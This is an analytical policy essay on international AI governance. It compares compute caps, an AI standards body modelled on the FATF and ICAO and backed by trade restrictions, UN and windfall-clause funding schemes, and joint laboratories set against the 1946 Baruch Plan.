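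Thresholds can also go out of date. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about two years a model trained at the cap would match today's 10²⁵-operation models. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would soon have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider wrong even if it were possible. A single discovery can reduce the computing power needed even faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold by itself.

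The drafters' answer is to restrict research as well as training. If this halved the yearly rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the cap would weaken by a factor of ten in about four years instead of two. But checking compliance depends on few people having the skills for this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and AI is taking over more of the work. When the drafters wrote in 2025, they thought that existing models could do little to advance superintelligence just by running. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI had become good at building its successors. The drafters say that once this happens, limits on training are not enough, and governments must also control what existing models do. An agreement signed now would therefore need more intrusive inspections than the one they drafted.

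## An AI standards body backed by trade restrictions

An AI standards body could start with any group of countries that buys enough AI, or makes enough of what AI developers need, whereas a treaty to cap AI training could not start without the United States and China. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify the governments that enforce them. Members would not buy AI products from uncertified countries or sell them advanced chips. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, made the case again in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. Trager (2026) sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but thinks governments could set up a standards body within months.

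### Certifying governments instead of companies

The organization would judge whether a government has put the standards into law and whether its regulators can enforce them. It would normally leave the companies to those regulators. In one version of the 2023 proposal, each country would have to license three things:

- the development and release of any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations
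- companies that train models above a certain size
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers

The superintelligence agreement uses the same figure of 10²⁴ operations as the threshold for a ban, while here it would only trigger a safety evaluation. Trager's 2026 article suggests other standards, under which governments might have to ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and let AI develop its own successors only under strict supervision.

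Having governments regulate their own companies helps protect trade secrets, since a foreign inspector who knows enough to judge a frontier model may also know enough to help copy it. But the organization would need some of the same knowledge to write good standards. Suppose a company discovers how to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power. The licensing threshold should then drop to a tenth of its previous level, but the company's government may not want its rivals to know why. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization could consider a government's recommendation without the technical explanation, or show the evidence only to a few trusted officials, as the IAEA does with intelligence reports. They expect these measures to solve only part of the problem.

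The standards would apply only to civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer. A government could therefore keep its certificate while its armed forces built AI systems that the standards would forbid companies to build.

Members would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They could also adopt a rule from existing export control groups, under which no member sells what another has refused to sell. In the stronger version of the plan, a country must write the restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments usually have to coordinate to punish an offender, and each would rather leave it to others. With the restrictions already in law, punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to coordinate to stop it.

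Trager and colleagues argue that WTO rules permit such restrictions under exceptions for safety and national security, provided they are not a disguised way to protect domestic companies. The restrictions would be easier to defend legally than a climate club's uniform tariff, because most of them would apply to the technology that causes the risk. The import ban is harder to defend where it covers ordinary goods made with the help of AI. It is also harder to enforce for those goods, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design, for example, a car door.

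### The Financial Action Task Force

The closest precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, created it in Paris in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. According to Trager, it has grown from 16 members to 40, including every major financial centre, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Non-member countries take part through regional groups (Austrian Finance Ministry, *Financial Action Task Force*).

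The FATF assesses countries rather than inspecting banks. In a "mutual evaluation", experts from other countries check whether a country's laws match the FATF's 40 recommendations and judge how well its system works in practice, against 11 intended results. A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to fix them by a deadline goes on the "grey list". One that does too little and won't cooperate goes on the "black list", which now consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar.

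Grey-listing does not prohibit any transaction. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* points out that American banks' legal duties come from American law, and that the grey list alone does not oblige them to investigate every customer from a listed country more closely. But a bank that mishandles a risky client can be fined billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to make dollar payments, so many banks find it simpler to do less business with listed countries.

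#### What a listing costs

Economists disagree about how much grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the drop at 1.3 to 2.6 percent. Both compare quarterly flows with quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $10 billion a quarter would lose $760 million by the first estimate and $130 million to $260 million by the second. The estimates differ partly because banks often pull back during the evaluation, before any announcement, and Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the further effect of the listing itself.

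Some older research found little or no effect. A study of 38 tax havens found no systematic change in their share of offshore banking. Another, based on monthly records of international payments, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments but sent about as many as before. The newer studies use more frequent data and control for more influences on capital flows, so it is reasonable to conclude that grey-listing hurts listed countries, though probably by less than the 2021 estimate.

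Lagarda and Verastegui also find that countries recover only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows after they leave the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A government that expects a lasting loss has more reason to reform before it is listed, but less reason afterwards.

#### Compliance on paper

None of these figures shows that listing reduces money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. But in October 2026 the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that evaluators had rated 84 percent of the results they assessed in the world's least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The two figures cover different groups of countries, but they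 are consistent with a common complaint that governments pass laws to get off the list and then do little to implement them. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2025 study arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while damaging their economies. The FATF's current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, gives more weight to results.

An AI body would face the same problem. Trager argues that its standards would be easy to verify because laws are public, so no inspectors are needed to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI accidents. But this shows only that the rule exists. To learn what companies actually do, the body would collect data from cloud providers and sign information-sharing agreements with leading developers. These sources would probably matter more than the legal review. Partial compliance is useful against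 money laundering but may be worth little for AI.

The FATF also has yet to show that it can discipline its most powerful member. It adopted an evaluation of the United States in October and plans to publish it in December. Bullough, in *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy*, writes that the United States has broken its promise to make shell companies more transparent, and asks whether the FATF can take on President Trump. There is reason for doubt, since the losses from grey-listing fall mainly on emerging and developing economies, and the threat of losing access to dollar payments means little to the country that issues the dollar.

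### Audits of aviation safety

Airlines work under a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards and audits how well each government supervises its own airlines and airports. Governments, rather than ICAO, enforce the standards by closing their airspace or airports to foreign airlines. The American aviation regulator runs its own assessments and can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country falls below ICAO standards. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet those standards. ICAO also helps countries that fall short. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

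Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the decline. Regulators could also learn from every crash, and no crash threatened the whole world. An AI body might have to write its most important rules before an accident has shown what they should require.

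The proposed organization would also help governments that lack expert regulators. They could ask it to monitor local companies while keeping the power to punish those companies themselves. This would cost less than building a new agency and would suit the many countries that use AI but will never train a frontier model.

### When a country would join

A government has reason to join if complying with the standards costs less than the markets and supplies it would lose by staying out are worth. In this invented example, compliance would cost a country $3 billion a year. The country gains $10 billion a year from AI trade, which includes selling AI products and buying chips, cloud services and models. Half of that comes from trade with the United States and half from trade with other countries, all of which have joined. The table shows what the country ends up with, in billions of dollars a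 year.

| | If it joins | If it stays out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States is a member | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | Join |
| The United States is outside, and members must stop trading with it | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 | Stay out |
| The United States is outside, but members still trade with it | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 | Join |

In general, a country joins if

cost of compliance < trade with members − trade with outsiders that it would have to give up

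In the second row the two kinds of trade cancel out, so the country stays out however little compliance costs. The rule that every member must enforce the restrictions therefore strengthens the body while the largest market is a member, but can destroy it if that market leaves. Trager and colleagues concede that the exit of a key state could set off a chain of departures, leaving a weaker agreement with voluntary restrictions or no agreement.

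An exemption for the United States, as in the third row, would keep this country in, but it would exempt the government whose companies do most of the world's frontier AI development.

Countries give up more when they comply with stricter standards. Nordhaus found that modest tariffs could support a modest carbon price but not a high one, and an AI body would similarly find accident reporting easier to enforce than a limit on capability. A country with its own frontier developers might also give up a lead over rivals by complying, which could outweigh any loss of trade.

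### Who controls the supplies

Trager lists several countries besides the United States that could refuse to supply an uncertified country. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and Germany could withhold optical equipment used in advanced chipmaking. South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply essential materials. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement of how quickly a refusal would hurt the uncertified country.

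| What AI developers need | Main suppliers | When a refusal would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, with German optics | After years, or sooner if repairs also stopped |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | Taiwan, with Japanese materials | After months |
| Fast memory | South Korea, United States | After months |
| Chip designs | United States | After months |
| Cloud services and frontier models | United States | At once |

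Another Foreign Affairs essay estimates that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the United States stayed outside, an uncertified country could rent computing power from those companies, so the members' refusal to sell it chips would have little effect. To close this gap, the members would have to stop supplying the United States too.

They could do so in theory, because making a frontier chip requires every stage of the supply chain. A group that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could cut off most of the new chips that American data centres depend on. But few governments would believe the threat. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, Dutch lithography machines contain American parts, and Washington has already shown with the shipping charge that it will threaten countries that support rules it dislikes.

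Trager thinks both the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. His prediction about the United States looks optimistic at the moment. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

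The United States might be more willing to accept standards it sets itself. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led standards body for frontier AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) explains that Hassabis would model it on the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers under a government agency's oversight. Such a body could become the American regulator that an international organization certifies, but it could also lead the US government to think it didn't need an international organization.

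### The American order of June 2026

Events in June showed how much of this leverage Washington already has. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, and wants the government to have options between inaction and a shutdown.

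A ban on chips or lithography machines could not work that fast, because the chips and machines already in place would keep running. The order also needed no international body, and foreign governments whose companies used the models had no formal say in it. But it worked because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on servers it owns or rents. The US government could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded, or one that a Chinese company was running in China. If it used this power often, foreign customers would have more reason to choose models it could not recall.

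The episode gives other governments a reason to want a standards body. Under an agreed procedure, a country could find out what it had to do to keep access to American models, and could object if the United States cut it off anyway. The United States has less reason to want such a body, because it would give up some of its freedom to act alone.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes that the United States use its trade leverage directly, by offering China a mutual slowdown and being ready to restrict trade if China refuses. Salib argues that the deal must be mutual because China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Two governments can reach a deal faster than forty can, but this plan relies on the United States wanting a slowdown and gives nobody leverage over the United States.

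### Other routes

#### Middle powers

Countries with large markets but few or no frontier developers, often called middle powers, could jointly set a standard for AI products and ban the sale of any that fail to meet it. This might influence American companies even if their government refused to join. After the European Union adopted its data protection law in 2016, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft followed its privacy rules to keep access to the European market. But a sales ban would not reach models that a company uses only internally.

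Middle powers would also have to agree on which models to cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that nearly all of them regulate the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in almost everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. The same model might therefore be covered in South Korea but not in Singapore. Certification can work across different laws if they achieve the same result, but a trade ban needs a definition of covered models that customs officials can apply.

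#### China's organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to be headquartered in China. The United States did not sign. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents a statement by G20 ministers on 2 September as the start of an American answer. China and the United States both belong to the G20, and the ministers agreed on policies to encourage innovation, training for workers, intellectual property, standards and investment in supply chains. These are mostly ways to spread and profit from AI, so the statement gives little evidence of whether the two powers could accept common safety limits.

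If China's organisation began to certify countries too, a government that failed one body's test could apply to the other. Each bloc might then relax its standards to attract members, or refuse the other's products and split the market. The two bodies might avoid this by recognising each other's certificates if both apply the same minimum standard, but each would then have to trust the other's evaluators.

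#### A bargain through the G20

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group, also thinks that finance is a better guide for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on global commercial infrastructure. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, would have independent panels judge both companies and states, and give market access to those that comply. The panels would assess results rather than adherence to detailed technical rules, which would be obsolete within months. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but insufficient, and wants a broader coalition such as the G20 to put pressure on both. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Shared warning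 signs are plausible without trust, but somebody would still have to be able to apply the brakes to a great power.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is a trade penalty, but the compact could give a standards body its first mandate. The FATF also started with a few sentences from a summit. The G20's membership suits the task fairly well because it includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU, but Taiwan is not a member and would need a separate arrangement.

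### One body or several

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for a single global AI institution had faded within a year. It judged the problems too varied and the politics too complicated for one body, and reported that many people expected overlapping institutions to develop instead.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) compares a central body with a fragmented system, drawing on the history of other international regimes. A central body can have more political influence, and a small country can more easily send experts to one set of meetings than to ten. It can also stop governments from choosing whichever forum has the easiest rules. But a large organisation may be slow and hard to reform, and it may have to weaken its rules to persuade everyone to join. The paper concludes that a badly designed central body could be worse than a fragmented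 system, because governments might be stuck with it.

Trade restrictions strengthen the case for a single body, at least for issuing the certificate. If three organisations published three different lists, a chip exporter would not know which countries to refuse, and a country on one list could point to its good standing with the other two organisations. Other tasks don't need a common list. One group of governments could work on military AI while another studied how AI affects children, and a failure in one set of talks would not delay the rest.

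Aviation combines the two approaches. ICAO sets minimum standards for all countries, and individual countries add stricter requirements for planes that enter their airspace. In 2015, soon after a Russian airliner from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai, Britain stopped flights to the resort without waiting for an international ruling. A similar arrangement for AI would let a government immediately close its market to a model it considered dangerous, while common minimum standards would protect countries whose markets are too small for their own bans to matter.

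## Shared funds and joint laboratories for AI

Some proposals for AI would reward countries for joining an agreement with money, access to models or a share in a jointly owned laboratory, whereas trade restrictions penalize countries that stay outside. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked for a $3 billion fund for developing countries. Some researchers go much further and propose giving one international laboratory a monopoly on the most dangerous work.

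### What a common fund could pay for

A common fund could pay for safety research, reward countries that accept limits, spread access to AI, or compensate people whom AI harms. Only the first two uses deal directly with free-riding.

Suppose a reliable way to test models for hidden abilities would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $40 million to each of five companies. No company would pay for it alone, although it is worth $200 million to the five together. If each paid $20 million, each would come out $20 million ahead, but each would gain more if the other four paid for it. A fund with fixed shares sets how much each company pays. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a small fund for such research, with £15 million from governments, companies and charities.

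Paying countries to accept limits, as the ozone fund did, deals with free-riding by the recipients. It also creates a new free-rider problem among the donors, because every rich country benefits when a poor one accepts a limit and would rather let the others pay.

Spreading access to AI is mostly redistribution. A data centre in Malawi serves people in Malawi, and the money spent on it can't also be spent in Nepal. Donors may have good reasons to pay, including fairness and the hope of new customers, but the aid solves a commons problem only if recipients must accept a limit to receive it.

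Compensation is also redistribution, unless the people who create the risk pay for it. Victims of oil spills can claim from international funds that charge oil importers by the ton. If someone could measure how risky each AI model was, a similar levy on developers would make them take into account some of the harm they might cause, though no fund could compensate anyone for the worst outcomes.

### The United Nations proposals

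The UN fund would spread access to AI. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by an advisory body to Guterres, recommended the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Guterres set out ways to finance it in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). This second report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity (tier 0) to those that build frontier models (tier 4). It estimates that $1 billion to $3 billion could help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country typically has a national AI strategy, some computing power in a university or ministry, and a small pool of specialists. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

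Donors, UN agencies and recipients' representatives would sit on the fund's steering committee, and independent experts would assess projects. The fund could release money as countries reached agreed milestones. The milestones in the report are steps to build capacity, such as writing a strategy or training staff, so the fund would not pay anyone to accept limits on AI.

Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. The report also suggests that technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions, which would raise $100 million to $500 million per trillion dollars. It cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But France and several other countries made that charge compulsory, while technology companies could stop donating at any time.

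Guterres set the target of $3 billion in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, and said this was less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations. In July he promised to send governments his recommendations "shortly", according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November he still described the fund as something he had proposed, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, which tracks this part of the UN's digital plans, lists one milestone, the submission of the 2025 report, and marks it completed. Two years after the recommendation, governments therefore had no fund to pay into, and none appears to have pledged money.

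The UN has a smaller fund for some of the same purposes. Since 2023 it has supported work on AI governance, public digital systems and open-source software. The fund had attracted $8.6 million in commitments by March 2026, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). That is about 0.3 percent of the amount Guterres wants for AI.

Much more money is available outside the UN. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation promised $1 billion over two years to widen the use of AI, with about $400 million each for health and education, according to 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*. An African summit in 2025 decided to set up a $60 billion AI fund. But the UN report warns that several such pledges were announced without a stated source of funding, and that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from any of them.

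### Voluntary and assessed contributions

Guterres's plan relies on voluntary contributions, so each government decides what to give. Most climate funds work the same way, and their record is discouraging. Under a system of assessed contributions, members instead agree on a total and a formula that sets the share each owes.

The largest of these funds is the Green Climate Fund, which asks governments for new pledges every few years. The United States pledged $3 billion in 2014 and paid $1 billion before President Trump stopped the payments. Under President Biden, it paid another $1 billion and pledged a further $3 billion. Trump cancelled the unpaid $4 billion in 2025, so the fund received a third of what the United States had promised. The smaller Adaptation Fund aimed to raise at least $300 million in 2025 and received about $135 million in new pledges, according to Devex's *The problem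 with zombie funds*.

The Adaptation Fund has also tried an automatic source of income. Under the Kyoto Protocol, it received 2 percent of the carbon credits that rich countries earned from projects in poorer ones. It raised about $200 million by selling these credits, but this income almost stopped when their price collapsed. A levy on AI chips or computing would be exposed to falling prices in the same way.

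If the AI fund instead billed governments for $1 billion a year, using the scale for the UN's regular budget, the United States would owe about $220 million and China about $200 million. A government that wanted to pay less would have to persuade the others to pay more, which is harder than quietly making a small pledge. But governments don't always pay what they owe. The United States owes large arrears on its UN dues, and Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) reports that the country has slashed its funding for the organisation. A country loses its General Assembly vote only when it owes two full years of dues. The American government is also unlikely to accept a compulsory bill for AI. Its science adviser told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International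 Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Voluntary funds can still raise large sums. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. It can tell donors how many people it has treated, whereas an AI fund would mostly have strategies and training courses to report.

A compromise is to let donors choose whether to pledge, but make their pledges legally binding. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi signed such pledges for periods of 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds against them so that Gavi could spend the money immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Binding pledges would suit an AI fund better than annual appeals, because a new government could not easily withdraw from its predecessor's commitment.

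### The windfall clause

AI companies might one day earn far more than any company has before. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed that these companies sign contracts promising in advance to give away part of any such profits for the benefit of humanity. The share would rise with a company's profits as a fraction of world output. The following table uses brackets like those in the proposal and assumes, for simplicity, world output of $100 trillion a year.

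| Part of the year's profits | Share given away | Payment by a company that earns $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | 0% | 0 |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% | $9 billion |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20% | $200 billion |
| Above $10 trillion | 50% | 0 |

The company would pay $209 billion, about a tenth of its profits and roughly 70 times Guterres's target. Today's companies would pay a tiny share of their profits. Saudi Aramco earned $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest profits on record, and would have owed about $600 million under these brackets.

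The promise has a low expected cost when a company thinks it is unlikely to have to pay. A company that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $2 trillion in a year has an expected cost of $209 million from that year's profits. If the chance rises to one in two, the expected cost is more than $100 billion, and the company has a strong reason to look for a way out. The best time to get signatures is therefore early, but the companies that sign early will be under the most pressure to break the promise later.

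OpenAI's history suggests that a company might rewrite its commitment to share profits. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in a 2025 restructuring, when large profits had begun to look possible but before any investor had reached the cap. The nonprofit received a stake of about a quarter of the company instead, so the public did not lose everything.

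O'Keefe and colleagues think that such a contract would be valid under American corporate law, but it could be hard to enforce. A company could book its profits in an affiliate that never signed, or spend them all on new data centres and report none. A company earning 2 percent of world output might also be too powerful for a court to control. A tax would be easier to collect, but the money would go to the company's home government, while the clause is meant to benefit people everywhere.

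The money would also come too late to pay for safety research, because a company owes nothing until it has built and sold the technology. The clause might help earlier by giving governments and companies less reason to race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of competing teams, each team takes more care if it minds a rival's victory less. Governments and companies would mind less if they trusted the winner to share, but the contract does not yet justify that much trust.

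### From a research centre to a monopoly

A joint laboratory pools work as well as money. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Its members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN publishes its results and does no military work.

Proposals for AI range from a research centre that would not restrict companies to a laboratory that would replace them in frontier development. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes two milder options, a joint safety project and a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or build AI systems for people the market serves badly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a laboratory with a monopoly on frontier development.

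| | Joint safety project | Frontier AI Collaborative | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members pool | Researchers, computing power and access to companies' models | Money, and AI systems that it buys or builds | All development of the most advanced AI |
| Who would control it | Member governments, through a scientific body | Member governments, in partnership with companies | Member governments, under a treaty |
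| What companies could still do | Everything they do now | Everything they do now | Build narrower or less capable systems |

A safety project is the easiest to start. It addresses a real free-rider problem, and members can publish results on subjects such as testing without giving away much. However, the best safety researchers often need to work on frontier models, which belong to companies. The project would have to persuade those companies to provide access, and it might hire people who would otherwise make the companies' models safer.

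A CERN for AI could not compete at the frontier on CERN's budget, which is roughly $1.5 billion a year. Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars, more than 300 times as much. If governments matched that investment but left companies free to continue, they would add another competitor to the race.

MAGIC would avoid this by having its members agree to a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI development outside the consortium. It would share the benefits among its members and give countries without frontier developers a say in how the technology develops. Researchers would join on the basis of expertise, although broad international representation is also a goal.

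#### Less inspection, more concentration

Giving one joint laboratory a monopoly on training large models makes inspection simpler, because any large training run elsewhere is a violation, whatever its purpose. If companies may train such models under certain rules, inspectors have to find out what each run did and whether it complied. The monopoly mainly saves work at declared sites, since inspectors would still have to look for hidden clusters. A cap on training would simplify inspection in the same way, but a joint laboratory lets research continue, so members have something to share.

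The same arrangement would concentrate great power in one place. If each member had one vote, countries with no AI industry could outvote the United States and China, which would probably refuse to join on those terms. If votes were allocated by computing power, those two would control the laboratory and the other members would have little more say than they have now. The laboratory would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and a single theft could give someone the world's most capable model.

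The country hosting a joint laboratory could seize it. Governments could divide the data centres among several countries, but a model is easy to copy, so whoever seized one site might still get the complete model.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments considered a monopoly of this kind once before, for atomic energy. In March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone would fail. Its most influential adviser was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Much of the work needed for a bomb is also needed for a power station, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge the government's intentions. The committee wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. A government that opened its own mine would be breaking the rules, whatever it meant to do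 with the uranium. The committee also wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that no government would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented a version of this to the United Nations in June. He added that violators must face swift punishment and that no country could veto that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the control system was working.

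The Soviet Union replied five days later with the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then discuss controls, and the veto would stay. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not pass the Security Council because of the Soviet veto, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

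Historians disagree about whether any plan could have worked, since Stalin already had a bomb project and would probably not have let foreigners run Soviet mines. But this plan's terms gave him good reasons to refuse. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources and stop its work while the United States still had bombs, and would then have depended on an authority in which America's friends had a majority. The United States, meanwhile, would not disarm based only on a promise. Neither country would take the first irreversible step, even though Hiroshima had made the danger clear.

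Agreeing on the order of steps would be just as hard for AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies shared their methods with a joint laboratory on its first day, Chinese researchers would learn them and could take that knowledge home if the agreement collapsed. China could restart its programme at any time, but the United States could not take back its lead. If the United States instead waited until inspections had proved reliable, China would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946.

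### Would sharing persuade states to accept limits?

Scholefield and colleagues see sharing as an incentive mainly for countries that cannot build frontier models. These countries give up little by accepting limits on such models, so a modest offer may be enough to persuade them. But their restraint adds little safety, because they could not have built the models anyway.

The leading states give up much more. Suppose advanced AI is worth $4 trillion to the country that gets it first, and the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning against a single rival. Racing is worth $2.4 trillion on average to the leader and $1.6 trillion to the rival. If a joint laboratory offers each country half of the benefits, or $2 trillion, the rival accepts and the leader refuses. The leader would accept 60 percent, but the rival would then do no better by joining than by racing.

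The danger of a race can change this. If a race had a 20 percent chance of destroying the whole prize and the joint laboratory were safe, racing would be worth only $1.92 trillion to the leader, which would then accept an equal split. In this example, the leader accepts half whenever it puts the chance of destruction above one in six. Benefit-sharing can therefore help two powers that already take the danger seriously. A fund of $3 billion can't buy restraint from a government that doesn't, because it is only about 0.1 percent of what the leader in this example expects to gain from racing.

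Leading states may also have a commercial reason to share AI. Scholefield and colleagues cite work by Claire Dennis and others suggesting that sharing could help a leading country win more of the world market. This might persuade the United States to pay for other countries' access to AI, but it gives the country no reason to limit its own models.

Sharing may matter most to the countries in between, such as those with the money to host large data centres or the skills to develop strong models within a few years. Their restraint is valuable, and they might gain more from secure access to the best models than from an expensive attempt to catch up. They would want that access guaranteed, though. After the American order that withdrew Anthropic's models in June, a country that relied on American access would have reason to keep its own programme.

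#### What spreads with the benefits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain, promising help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounce nuclear weapons. Nearly every country joined, although alliances and fear of a neighbour's bomb probably influenced many of them more than the offer of reactors. Such help can also contribute to weapons development. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

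The risk of sharing AI depends on what donors share. If a country uses a model over the internet, the provider can watch for misuse and cut off access, and the possibility of losing access gives the country a reason to keep its promises. A country with a copy of the model can remove the safeguards and keep using it after breaking the agreement. Training and data in local languages carry much less risk, and they make up a good part of what the UN proposes.

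Deciding where to put computing power is harder. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, a third of Guterres's $3 billion would buy about 32,000 chips, or 640 for each of 50 countries. A national cluster of 640 chips would be too small to train a frontier model quickly, but 40 times the size at which the proposed superintelligence agreement would require monitoring. At the November summit in Barbados, participants proposed shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Inspectors could monitor five regional pools more easily than 50 national clusters. But each pool would hold about 6,400 chips, and anyone who gained control of one could train a much larger model than they could on a national cluster.
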